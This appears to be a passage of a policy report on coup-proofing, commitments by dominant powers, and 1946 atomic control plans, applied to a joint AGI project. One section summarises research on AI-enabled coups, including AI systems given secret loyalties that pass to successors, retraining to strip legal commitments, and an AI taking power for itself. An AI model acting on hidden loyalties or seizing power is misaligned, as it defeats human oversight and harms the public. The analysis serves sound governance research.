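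In *Preventing Coups d'état* (2018), the political scientist Erica De Bruin tested whether this "counterbalancing" works, using new data on states' security forces over time and sixteen case studies. She found that it makes a coup attempt less likely to succeed, mainly because some soldiers have an incentive to resist, rather than because plotters cannot coordinate with so many separate forces. A presidential guard whose pay and status depend on the president could lose both if the regular army removes him.

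The main drawback of counterbalancing is resentment. Regular officers dislike losing money and status to a rival force, and an early paper by De Bruin, summarised in Hamilton College's *De Bruin Presents on Coups and Civil War*, found that counterbalancing frequently provokes the coups it is meant to prevent. *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (De Bruin 2020) also reports that counterbalancing makes coups less likely to succeed but can provoke more attempts. Suppose a new guard cuts the success rate from 50% to 25% but doubles the yearly risk of an attempt from 4% to 8%. The risk of losing power stays at 2% a year, and the country suffers more fighting.

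The second force can also turn on its creator or on the army. In July 2023 members of Niger's presidential guard overthrew the president, and the guard's commander took his place. Sudan's ruler Omar al-Bashir built up a paramilitary, the Rapid Support Forces, partly to protect himself from the army. It helped the army remove him in 2019, and the two have fought each other since April 2023, with tens of thousands dead.

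### What officers expect of one another

Ethos, pay and rivalry affect what officers want, but during a coup an officer also has to guess who will win. Singh argues in *Seizing Power* that this guess usually determines which side the officer backs. He collected data on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants.

An officer who hears on the radio that the army has deposed the president could lose his career or his life if he fights on the losing side, and one officer can seldom change the outcome. He therefore does best to join whichever side he expects other officers to join, even if he would prefer the other side to win. Because the other officers reason the same way, an army may go along with a coup that most of its members dislike, or defend a government that most of them dislike. Weingast's groups face a similar problem when they decide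 whether to challenge a ruler.

Plotters try to create the belief that they have already won, which Singh calls "making a fact". A review of the book in Australian Outlook explains that they bluff senior officers into thinking most of the army has already joined. This helps explain why plotters hurry to seize broadcasting stations. Singh also found that coups by higher-ranking officers succeed more often, probably because commanders can arrange support in advance. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État* quotes the point that well-coordinated plotters may not need to move troops, only to announce that they have taken power.

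Coups can fail even when senior officials lead them. The Soviet plotters of August 1991 included the defence minister and the head of the KGB, but they let Boris Yeltsin rally opposition from a tank in Moscow, and the coup collapsed within three days. In Spain in 1981, armed Civil Guards held the parliament and a general put tanks on the streets of Valencia. King Juan Carlos appeared on television in uniform and ordered the army to uphold the constitution, and nearly all the other commanders stayed loyal. His order gave them a common signal to follow, and the constitution made him the obvious person to give it.

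Soldiers therefore obey partly because they expect each other to obey. A plotter must persuade many people quickly, without telling most of them beforehand. He needs only a few to act (five colonels led the 2020 coup in Mali), but he needs a great many to stand aside, so he is restrained by the number of people who could intervene and whom he cannot be sure of.

### If AI replaces the people who might refuse

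Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could remove this restraint. They consider AI systems that surpass the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning and cyber attack. They think the people most likely to use such systems to stage a coup are heads of state, military officials and leaders of the organisations that build the most advanced AI, and that this could happen even in an established democracy.

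Their starting point, in the forum summary of *AI-enabled coups*, is close to Hume's, that even dictators now rely on soldiers and civil servants. The report describes three ways in which AI might change this:

- A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. He would then not have to win over officers, share the proceeds with them or worry about what they expect of one another.
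- Someone who helps to build an AI system could give it a secret loyalty. An army might test the system, find that it follows lawful orders and deploy it widely, without discovering that it would serve its maker in a crisis. If AI systems design their successors, they might pass the loyalty on.
- A few people could have sole access to AI far better than anyone else's. They could use it to plan a coup, break into military computers or develop new weapons before others knew that such systems existed.

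A plotter would not have to automate a whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces stayed out.

Replacing soldiers with AI increases the danger of a coup by more than the number of soldiers replaced suggests. If 100 soldiers decide independently and each has a 5% chance of refusing an order, they are very unlikely to all obey. But 100 copies of one AI system would probably all obey or all refuse, so with the same 5% chance of refusal, the chance that all obey is nearer 95%. Unlike a general, who cannot rehearse a coup with his troops, the owner of an AI system could also try the order on a private copy thousands of times and retrain it if it refused.

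AI copies that all refuse to help with a coup might be a better safeguard than soldiers, because an AI system firmly committed to the law would not fear for its career or wait to see which side was winning. Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers train AI systems not to help with coups, test them for secret loyalties and give several parties access to the most advanced capabilities. But a host with the model weights and enough engineers could retrain the system to remove its commitment to the law, so a charter clause requiring law-abiding AI would not constrain the host unless others could stop the retraining.

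A plotter would also have to trust the AI. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* argues that someone who uses AI to seize power could not easily use people to control the AI at the same time. An AI with its own goals could then take power for itself. A careful leader might hold back for this reason, much as an emperor might fear his guard, but a leader who has watched the system obey him for a year probably would not.

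Automating an army also takes time. Legislators have to pay for the machines, officers have to accept them, and each step gives people who will lose influence a chance to object. This is a good reason to doubt that a coup of this kind is close whenever an AI system does well on a test. But Madison's legislators were also supposed to notice a military build-up, and a government that fears a foreign rival has strong reasons to automate quickly. Opponents with comparable AI could watch for plots and resist them, as a rival force does, but that protection disappears if one party's AI is far ahead.

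The argument is convincing if AI becomes that capable and states let it control enough force. Nobody yet knows how much force they will let it control, and past coups cannot settle the question because every plotter so far has needed other people's help.

### From an obedient army to a joint project

When a host country takes over a joint project, its soldiers are following their government's orders, unlike in a coup. The obedience that protects citizens from their army therefore also makes the army more likely to carry out a seizure against foreign partners. When Egypt's President Nasser nationalised the Suez Canal in 1956, his officials took over the offices of the canal company, whose shareholders were mostly foreign, on the night he announced it.

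The coup statistics are also a poor guide to how often such a government would break the rules, because Powell and Thyne exclude 52 cases in which a sitting chief executive seized extra powers. A host government that already runs the project day to day is more like those leaders than like a rebellious colonel.

The need for willing people does carry over as long as the host's leader depends on guards and engineers, and the treaty can make them more likely to refuse. If the host's parliament wrote the ban on seizure into domestic law, an officer who refused an order to seize the asset could say he was obeying the law. Foreign engineers in jobs the host could not quickly fill would have less reason to obey its government. Clear rules, as in Weingast's theory, would also help the staff resist together.

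Payments and monitoring carry over less well from armies to the asset's host. As the host grows surer that a seizure would succeed, the payment needed to keep it obedient rises towards the full value of the asset, and inspectors who monitor the host cannot make anyone punish a breach.

The closest equivalent of a rival force would be other members holding equipment that the AI needs, so that the host's operators could not use the AI alone. Locks on nuclear weapons similarly prevent the officers who have custody of the weapons from using them on their own. De Bruin's findings suggest that such an arrangement would make a seizure less likely to succeed, but that the host might resent it enough to attempt one before it was in place.

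## Have strong states and companies kept to rules they could break?

A joint project would depend on promises that a strong party makes to outsiders, or to a board with no troops. States and companies have made many such promises, keeping some for decades and breaking others within days. Whether they kept a promise depended largely on how far ahead the strong party was, what it still needed from the others, and what it would have lost by breaking its word.

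### American restraint after 1945

When the Second World War ended, the United States made perhaps half of the world's manufactured goods, owned most of its monetary gold and had the only atomic bombs. It could have dictated terms to Western Europe and Japan, or withdrawn. Instead, between 1944 and 1951, it led the founding of the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank, the United Nations and NATO, which gave weaker governments some say over what it did.

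The political scientist Ikenberry (2000) argues in *After Victory* that a state made newly powerful by winning a major war can dominate other states, abandon them, or build an order they will accept. Weaker states will join such an order only if they believe the winner won't later dominate or desert them. The winner therefore ties itself to shared institutions, giving up some immediate gains in return for rules that will keep favouring it. These institutions "limit the returns to power", so a state that loses one dispute doesn't lose everything. Ikenberry thinks a larger lead makes the bargain easier to strike, because the leader has more to offer and the others have more to fear.

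The United States still needed bases, markets and allies against the Soviet Union, and ruling its partners by force would have been expensive. Ikenberry (2005), in *Power and liberal order*, adds that American democracy made the promise more believable, because foreign governments could watch Washington make policy and could lobby to change it.

Realists, who explain international order by the distribution of power, reply that the institutions mattered little. Some think the Soviet threat held NATO together, and they expected the alliance to weaken once the threat was gone. NATO survived, which is probably Ikenberry's best evidence. Other realists think the strongest state maintains order with rewards and threats. In their view, NATO's survival shows only that nobody was strong enough to oppose the United States. In *The Problem of International Order Revisited* (2001), Schweller praises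 Ikenberry's account of strategic restraint but doubts that binding institutions effectively limit the leading state. In a later exchange between Jervis, Nau and Schweller, one suggested mechanism for binding states is habit, but its proponent thinks habit is weak when vital interests are at stake.

The best evidence comes from cases where a powerful state had strong reasons to break the rules. Under the postwar monetary system, the United States promised to exchange other governments' dollars for gold at $35 an ounce. In August 1971, with more dollars abroad than it had gold to cover, President Nixon stopped the exchange without consulting his allies. He also put a 10% surcharge on imports to make them revalue their currencies, and they agreed to do so within four months. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq after failing to win a new Security Council resolution, and France and Germany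 objected but could not stop it. The World Trade Organization's appeals body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of judges. None of these actions led its allies to break with it. The institutions seem to have shaped many ordinary decisions but restrained the United States much less when it cared strongly about the outcome.

By 2005 Ikenberry thought the arrangement was under strain, because the Soviet collapse had made it easier for Washington to act alone. He still expected the United States to go on working through rules, mainly because imperial rule would be too expensive and because the country would want good institutions in place before rising powers caught up. A state with a decisive advantage might not have either reason. Ikenberry returned to the argument in *Reflections on After victory* (2019), which considers the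 Iraq war and the rise of China.

### Intelsat

Intelsat, the international satellite organization, is a clearer case of a leading state agreeing to give up control of a joint project and then doing so. The United States had the technology and money to build a global network alone, and Forethought finds that it came under no substantial foreign pressure to share one. In 1962 Congress set up a private company, COMSAT, to build the network with other countries, and COMSAT ordered the first satellite before the partners had signed anything.

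The interim agreements of 1964 gave members votes in proportion to their expected use of the system. The United States began with 60.1%, and a limit on new members' votes kept its share from falling below 50.5%. It could therefore block any decision, but fourteen kinds of important decision also needed another 12.5% of the votes. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so some European members had to agree. On budgets, contracts, launches and the satellites themselves, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% if members had not agreed after 60 days, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them for good. In practice, members took most decisions unanimously.

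European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, but realised they lacked the technology. They accepted temporary American control in return for a promise to renegotiate. Talks began in 1969, and the new agreements took effect in 1973. They capped the American vote at 40% however much the United States used the system, moved management from COMSAT to Intelsat by 1979, and allowed members to set up regional systems under certain conditions.

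The United States had good reasons to keep the promise. A satellite cannot carry calls to a country without a ground station there, so the network needed foreign consent. It also needed radio frequencies, which an international body allocated with one vote per country. And the United States wanted the network mainly to draw developing countries away from the Soviet Union, so taking it over would have defeated much of the purpose.

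Everyone also expected the American lead in satellites to shrink. Washington tried to make the interim agreements last as long as possible, then gave up some control that it would have found harder to defend later. It was less generous where it still had a monopoly. France and West Germany needed an American rocket to launch their Symphonie satellite in 1974, and the United States supplied one on condition that they did not run the satellite commercially. This was one reason Europe built its own rocket, Ariane.

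Forethought accepts that the United States might refuse a similar trade over AGI if it expected its lead to grow. It also leaves open whether anyone could enforce the members' commitments after one of them gained a decisive advantage. Intelsat's history cannot settle that question, because its leading member could not use the network to coerce the rest.

### Ukraine and the Budapest Memorandum

In both of these cases the leading state made concessions while it was ahead. Ukraine's partners instead wanted Ukraine, the weaker party, to give something up first. When the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads, 176 intercontinental missiles and a fleet of bombers remained on Ukrainian soil. The common account that Ukraine gave up the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal in exchange for promises Russia later broke is roughly right about the hardware, but overstates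 what Ukraine could do with it.

The nuclear weapons that Ukraine gave up were more a potential deterrent than a working one, because Moscow held the launch codes. Ukraine had custody of the weapons. It took over running the bases, asked the officers there to swear loyalty to Kyiv, and claimed that it could prevent a launch from its territory, but it couldn't fire the missiles itself. Its engineers might have bypassed the codes in a year or two. However, Ukraine had no plant for making or servicing warheads, and the missiles were designed to reach North America rather than targets in nearby Russia.

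If Ukraine had tried to build that deterrent, Russia might have attacked before the work was finished, as in Fearon's model of preventive war, and the West would have isolated a country whose economy was already collapsing. Ukraine chose to send the warheads to Russia, and the last left in 1996. It received fuel for its power stations, debt relief and American money for dismantling the missiles.

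Ukraine also received the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, in which Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders and not to use force or economic coercion against it. American officials insisted on the word "assurances" because "guarantees" might have committed the United States to fight. If a dispute arose, the signatories had to consult one another. If anyone attacked or threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons, the signatories had to seek help for it from the Security Council, where Russia has a veto.

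In "The Case for a Ukrainian Nuclear Deterrent" (1993), the political scientist John Mearsheimer argued that Ukraine should keep the nuclear weapons it had inherited from the Soviet Union, since it could not match Russia's conventional forces and no one else would guarantee its safety. Russia seized Crimea in 2014. Its foreign minister later claimed that the 1994 Budapest Memorandum had only forbidden Russia to use nuclear weapons against Ukraine, although the text also commits Russia to respect Ukraine's borders. In 2022 Russia launched a full-scale invasion.

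Russia had a large advantage over Ukraine, but it sold oil and gas to Europe and kept much of its money in Western banks. After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, Western governments imposed fairly mild sanctions. After it invaded in 2022, they froze about $300 billion of its central bank's reserves and sent weapons to Ukraine, whose forces stopped the Russian army outside Kyiv. Russia therefore lost a lot by breaking its promise, but the risk of such losses did not deter it, probably because its government expected a quick victory and a response as weak as the one in 2014. In terms of the break-even test, it overestimated its chance of success and underestimated the loss from failure.

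The members of a joint project would be in Ukraine's position if they shipped their chips to the host in exchange for votes.

### OpenAI's board

The directors of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had a clear legal right to dismiss its chief executive, but it proved to be of little use when they exercised it in November 2023. A nonprofit board controlled the company and owed its duty to humanity rather than to investors. On 17 November four of the six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. They needed nobody's permission, and Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion and supplied the computers, had no vote.

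Within three days of Altman's dismissal, Microsoft had offered jobs to him and any colleagues who wanted to follow. More than 700 of OpenAI's about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. By 22 November OpenAI had agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board. In 2024 a law firm that reviewed the episode for the new board found that the old board had acted within its authority, but the firm did not think Altman's conduct had required his removal.

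Nobody had to break a rule to defeat the board, because the employees were free to resign and Microsoft was free to hire them. The directors could have held out and let the employees leave, but the work would then have continued at Microsoft, which had the computers and a licence to OpenAI's technology. The directors had the power to decide, but they had neither custody of the project nor any real means of stopping it.

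The staff had several motives. Many liked Altman, the board hardly explained itself, and a planned share sale that valued the company at $86 billion would have made some of them rich. The episode complicates the hope that engineers will protect a charter by refusing unlawful orders, because here their refusal overturned a lawful decision by the board, which was supposed to be in charge. Employees of a joint project might also side with the host, especially if it paid them well or they thought the other members were holding back their work.

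### Anthropic's changed pledge

A company that sets rules for itself can also change them. In September 2023 the AI company Anthropic published a policy on dangerous capabilities, promising to pause the training of more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind what those models could do. The company could amend the policy with its board's approval, after consulting a trust it had set up to represent the public interest.

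Anthropic changed its safety policy in February 2026. Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy relied more on published safety plans and regular risk reports.

Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It added that tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a dangerous threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that no company could provide the strictest safeguards alone. These are serious reasons, and a pause by one company out of several might well have achieved little. But Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023. The pledge lost its force as keeping it came closer to requiring an expensive pause, when outsiders would most have wanted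 to rely on it.

Anthropic was in too weak a position to hold back, or believed it was. It needed customers, investors and staff, and could have lost all three to rivals by pausing. A holder of a decisive advantage could not give this reason. The revised policy commits Anthropic to more when it has a large lead. But the company would judge for itself whether it was well ahead, and a company far enough ahead could amend the policy again without worrying about how its customers or competitors would respond.

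### The White House accord

Seven months later, on 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check those controls, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent committee of its board oversee the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the law firm Baker Botts, in *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism. It also doesn't name a common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so each company can choose who checks it and largely how.

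On 4 October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and gave it 120 days to make recommendations. Clayton promised that the government would be "the cop on the beat", according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). He said the group was considering mandatory incident reports, and gave the example of Anthropic's AI agents sending 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during tests.

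The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the task force. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, they agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They would also "aim" to have their board committees meet by the end of January. These deadlines made the promise more specific, but none had passed by early December, so the companies had not yet had to keep it.

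The companies are much weaker than the government, and they need its goodwill. A company that ignored the accord would risk bad publicity and perhaps stricter laws. It might also face the Federal Trade Commission, which has long treated broken public promises as deception and is already investigating several AI companies. These are real incentives to comply, but they come from a state with authority over the companies, and the host of a joint project would have no such authority above it.

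The accord also addresses a different danger, since its controls are meant to check that AI systems behave as their developers intend. A developer or government could pass every check while using an AI system to seize power, because the system would be behaving as intended.

### No decisive advantage in the record

None of these parties held a decisive advantage. The United States in 1945 came closest, but it still faced the Soviet army. Russia could not subdue Ukraine, and the AI companies can't defy their own government. These cases therefore show only how parties behave while they still need or fear others, and more cases of the same kind would not show what they would do without those restraints.

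A closer comparison is a treaty between a state and a far weaker partner, with no outsider willing to step in. In 1868 the United States signed a treaty with the Lakota Sioux at Fort Laramie, after a war in which they and their allies had made several army forts too costly to keep. The treaty reserved the Black Hills for the Sioux and barred any further transfer of land unless three-quarters of their adult men signed. An army expedition found gold in the hills in 1874. War followed, and in 1877 Congress took the hills under an agreement that only about a tenth of the men had signed. The Supreme Court awarded the Sioux more than $100 million in 1980, but not the land, and they have refused the money. The promise lasted less than ten years and failed once the Sioux could no longer punish the army for breaking it.

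Strong states don't always behave this way. France could occupy Monaco in a day and has shown no sign of wanting to. Law may be part of the reason, and so may attitudes towards conquest, which have changed a great deal since 1877. But France would also gain very little by breaking its word and taking Monaco, far less than the host of a successful AGI project would gain by breaking its own.

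## How did planners try to share control of the atomic bomb?

In 1946 the United States, the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give up its bombs, and its sole control of the means of making them, to an international system. The offer was never adopted, but the Americans who drafted it had considered what would happen if a country seized the shared plants on its own soil. A joint AI project would face the same danger from its host country. The drafters expected little from promises or guards and relied mainly on the plants' locations.

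### Why a ban with inspectors would fail

In January 1946 the US secretary of state, James Byrnes, asked a committee under Dean Acheson to study international control of atomic energy. The committee gave the work to five consultants. Their chairman, David Lilienthal, ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned power company. J. Robert Oppenheimer had led the laboratory that designed the bomb, and the other three were business executives. In March the consultants set out a plan in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which historians usually call the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

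Planners began with the most popular idea, an agreement to outlaw the bomb. It was weak because atomic power and atomic bombs require largely the same work. A government could comply for years while lawfully mining uranium and making material that could also be used in bombs. Its neighbours would have only its word that it would go no further, and their suspicion would give them a reason to start secret programmes of their own.

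Many people thought international inspectors could keep the atomic bomb under control. Barnard and his fellow consultants started from the same idea, but concluded unanimously that inspection could not be the main safeguard while governments ran the plants. By one estimate, a single uranium separation plant would need 300 inspectors. They would have to question people of every rank and keep track of scientists, probably including students. They would also need to know as much as the people they were watching, because they could not search intelligently for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of. The consultants doubted that able people would want such a dreary job.

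The US Joint Chiefs of Staff (1946) were even more pessimistic. They thought effective control was "virtually impossible" while nations kept their full sovereignty, and warned that inspection that was 99% effective would guarantee nothing. Like Hobbes, they thought the final solution was a single state above the rest, but they considered this unattainable for the time being. They still wanted to keep looking for a workable system, because the alternative was an arms race.

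### Ownership and strategic balance

The consultants proposed to take the dangerous work away from individual nations. Under the plan in Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, an Atomic Development Authority attached to the United Nations would run all uranium and thorium mines, all plants that made bomb material, and all research on atomic explosives. Governments and companies would keep the safer work, such as ordinary research and power reactors. The reactors would run on "denatured" fuel, which the Authority would treat to make it unsuitable for bombs.

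International ownership would make secret breaches much easier to recognise. Inspectors would not have to work out why a government was running a uranium mine, because no government could lawfully run one. As the Acheson-Lilienthal report put it, "it is not the motive but the operation which is illegal". Uranium is also the only natural substance that can sustain a chain reaction, so whoever controlled it controlled the starting material for every bomb.

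A government could still openly seize the Authority's plants inside its borders. The report assumes that the Authority could not prevent this by force. United Nations guards might be desirable, but they would be "little more than a token" against the host country's army. The report therefore recommends that the charter spread the plants and stockpiles among countries to maintain a "strategic balance". If one country seized the plants on its territory, its rivals could seize similar plants on theirs, and the first country would gain no lead.

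The consultants also wanted to slow down any country that seized the Authority's plants. The Authority would design the plants to pose as little danger as possible, keep its stocks of fissile material small and denature them where it could. The Acheson-Lilienthal report estimates that even after a seizure, a country would need a year or more to make enough bombs to significantly affect a war. The seizure would be a clear warning to the public elsewhere, and other governments would have most of that year to respond.

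Suppose that, in the base case of the break-even test, the other countries respond to a seizure by taking over their own plants. The host then gets an ordinary arms race worth only 5, instead of sole control worth 20, and the break-even chance of success rises from 70% to (8 + 20)/(5 + 20), or 112%. Because this is above 100%, the host does better to keep the rules even if it is certain to capture the plants, a result that heavier penalties cannot produce.

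This works only if the others move quickly and the delay is real. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, point out that denaturing of the kind the planners had in mind is not technically possible, although people believed in it at the time. Spreading the plants, which was meant to stop any country from getting far ahead, would also have brought every host country closer to a bomb. The financier Bernard Baruch, who later presented the American plan, said that a country starting from nothing might need several years to make a bomb, while one that seized a working plant might need only twelve months, or less if it had prepared in secret.

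It is also unclear what a balance among nations would have meant. If the five permanent members of the Security Council had each hosted a fifth of the plants, the Soviet Union would have had one-fifth, and the United States and countries the Soviets regarded as its partners would have had the rest. The consultants left the distribution for others to negotiate.

The year of warning is the hardest part to reproduce in a joint AI project, because it came from the slow work of making bomb material. A host that seized a data centre with a finished AI system inside might be able to use it the same day, so the other members would need to already have working systems of their own.

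### The years before the balance existed

When the consultants wrote their report, all the large plants were in the United States. A balance would exist only once the Authority had built similar plants elsewhere, which would take years. Until then, the consultants acknowledged, other countries could find security only in America's peaceful intentions or in secret programmes of their own.

Under the Acheson-Lilienthal plan, the Authority would begin with raw materials and could take over production plants later. Atomic plants would remain in the United States throughout, so the report acknowledges that a collapse at any point would leave the country "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons". Acheson's committee added in its covering letter that the United States would have to stop making bombs at some stage, but not necessarily when the Authority began work.

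This probably reassured American senators. But the Soviet Union had to open itself to foreign surveyors and surrender control of its uranium in return for a promise that the United States would give up its bombs some years later. This was a commitment problem, because the United States could take the early benefits and then refuse to give up its bombs. The Americans had a similar worry about any plan that required them to give up their bombs first, because the Soviet Union could then refuse to let the surveyors in.

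The consultants treated the order of steps as a matter for diplomats. They wrote that the order might decide whether other countries accepted the plan, but would not affect whether the plan could work. I think this was their main mistake. The plan relied on the balance of plants to protect countries from one another, so delaying the balance also delayed protection for every country except the one that already had bombs.

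The planners answered the charge that the plan simply preserved the American lead by pointing out that the lead was temporary. They expected the situation to change profoundly within five to twenty years. Any workable plan would probably end the lead sooner, because the United States would have to share what it knew. Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosures might save up to a year for a country that could otherwise build a bomb in five years. The United States would therefore also have taken a risk at the start, though a much smaller one than giving up its bombs.

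The schedule would have been more even if the first plants abroad had been built before the Authority took over foreign uranium, or if the United States had put its bombs in sealed storage while the surveyors worked. The talks never got far enough to show whether either government would have accepted such terms.

### Baruch adds punishment

President Truman chose Baruch to present the American proposal to the new twelve-member United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946), his speech of 14 June, kept the international authority and the worldwide distribution of plants but put much more emphasis on punishment. Baruch wanted the treaty to set penalties in advance for possessing a bomb, making bomb material or seizing the Authority's property. He argued that "the bomb does not wait upon debate," so no great power should be able to use its Security Council veto to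 protect itself from these penalties.

The consultants had expected other countries to respond to a seizure "alone or in concert", which they could do without anyone's vote. Punishing a great power would probably mean war, whatever the veto rules were, so Zaidi and Dafoe think the veto was probably strategically worthless. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates privately called the clause "unrealistic". It would have been least realistic against the United States during the transition, because no other country had a bomb.

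Baruch's clause had some merit. An offender with a veto could stop the Security Council from authorising a response, and hesitant governments could use that as an excuse to do nothing. A rule agreed in advance would make it harder to dispute whether a seizure called for action, much as a clear constitutional limit helps Weingast's groups act together. But the rule would still need countries strong enough to enforce it.

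Baruch insisted that the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after a system of control, including punishments, was working. He argued that no country would give up "winning weapons" for words alone. Zaidi and Dafoe find a "hidden U.S. veto" in this arrangement. The plan began with a survey of Soviet resources, so the United States could learn a good deal and then abandon the process before giving up much itself.

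### The Soviet reply

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed roughly the opposite order. Countries would ban the production and use of atomic weapons and destroy all stocks within three months. The three months would start at signature according to a cable from the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), but at the treaty's entry into force according to Zaidi and Dafoe. Either way, the United States would have to destroy its bombs before anyone had a working system to detect new ones.

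Gromyko insisted on sovereignty, and his draft left each country to punish violators within its own borders. A Dutch delegate, Eelco van Kleffens, replied by citing earlier weapons bans that had failed, according to Papers Past's *Soviet's Proposal*. In late July Gromyko said that the Security Council could also impose sanctions, but the Soviet Union wanted to keep the veto there. Papers Past's *Atomic Energy Control* reported that he also thought the Americans greatly exaggerated the value of inspection.

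The Soviet position on inspection softened that autumn. In October one of the delegation's scientific advisers warned Moscow that the Soviet Union seemed to oppose verification altogether, according to the historian David Holloway in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. Cables from Stalin's papers show that in November he approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies. But his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, had just condemned the Baruch Plan as a way to maintain the American monopoly. The Soviet Union also kept arguing that nations should own and run their atomic plants, according to Freeman and Yaker's *Disarmament and Atomic Control* (1958).

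| | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Soviet proposal of June 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who runs dangerous plants** | International authority | International authority | National governments |
| **Where the process starts** | Control of uranium and thorium | Survey of uranium and thorium | Ban on atomic weapons |
| **When the United States gives up its bombs** | At a later stage, left to negotiation | Once controls and penalties are working | Within three months |
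| **What deters a violation** | Similar plants elsewhere and time to respond | Dispersed plants and punishment without a veto | National punishment, and sanctions subject to a veto |

### Why the talks failed

At the end of December 1946, ten members of the commission voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. According to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), the negotiators admitted to a stalemate in 1948 and suspended their talks in November 1949.

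There may have been no order of steps that both governments would have accepted. In August 1945, Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would not have given it up, and had understood that Truman would not give up his bombs either. The Americans were sending most of their soldiers home and believed they needed the bomb to deter the Soviet army in Europe. Zaidi and Dafoe consider the failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes would each have been enough. By mid-1946, they write, the American administration had lost whatever hope it had in the plan, and both sides were negotiating largely for propaganda.

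The dispute over timing narrowed for a while after the monopoly ended. In January 1952 the Soviet Union stopped asking for a ban before anything else and proposed to do everything simultaneously. Acheson, by then secretary of state, said that year that he would consider it. By 1954 the West was again insisting that control come first. Freeman and Yaker thought that an eleven-year arms race, large stockpiles and mutual distrust had made international ownership obsolete by 1957. Neither country would now have to disarm while the other held a monopoly, but both had far more weapons to give up or hide.

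The episode is poor evidence about whether strategic balance would have deterred a seizure, because no plant was ever transferred. It is better evidence that a country with a monopoly will find it hard to agree on a route to balance, though Zaidi and Dafoe caution that it is a single case. Countries that start a joint AI project before any of them has the asset could avoid part of the problem by spreading the computers evenly from the beginning. Forethought's plan would instead put about half the computers in the United States.

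### Four years with the only bombs

The United States had the only atomic bombs until the Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949. People often cite these years as proof that a country can hold overwhelming power without abusing it. According to declassified figures, the US stockpile was 2 bombs in 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949.

Even these numbers overstate what it could have done. In the summer of 1948 none of the 50 bombs was assembled, and 39 men needed more than two days to put one together. The air force had only about 30 aircraft that could carry the bombs, and they needed bases in other countries to reach most Soviet targets.

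Some people wanted to use the American monopoly on the bomb while it lasted. In January 1946 General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wrote that if Americans were "ruthlessly realistic" they would destroy any untrusted country's capacity to make atomic weapons before it became a threat. Two months later he signed the covering letter to the Acheson-Lilienthal report. In the late 1940s the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that the West should be ready to threaten war to make the Soviet Union accept international control. Winston Churchill, then out of office, told the American ambassador in April 1948 that the West should threaten to raze Soviet cities unless the Soviet Union withdrew from Berlin and eastern Germany.

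The United States may never have followed this advice because it could not have won easily. In May 1949 a committee of officers under General Hubert Harmon studied a plan to drop 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. They estimated that the attack would kill as many as 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30% to 40%, but would not make the Soviet Union surrender or seriously hinder its army's advance into Western Europe. Stalin seems to have seen similar limits, since he blockaded West Berlin for almost a year while only the United States had the bomb. Wu concludes that the bomb was too powerful to use for influencing which countries joined which side.

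American leaders may also have thought they had plenty of time. Early in 1946 the Joint Chiefs of Staff expected that a great power starting from scratch would need five to seven years to make atomic explosives with foreign help, and fifteen to twenty without it. In July 1949 the CIA still thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. The American stockpile was growing quickly, so even a government willing to attack had reason to wait until it had more bombs. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb about four years before the CIA's most likely date.

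Others give more weight to conscience and politics. The political scientist Scott Silverstone argues in *Preventive War and American Democracy* (2007) that a widespread belief that preventive war was wrong restrained American leaders. Some direct evidence supports this. In September 1950 the air force suspended General Orvil Anderson, the head of its war college, after he told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic bomb sites in a week if ordered to. On 1 September Truman had called preventive war a weapon "of dictators, not of free democratic countries". Public statements like Truman's are weaker evidence than private ones, because no president would want to announce that he was considering a surprise attack.

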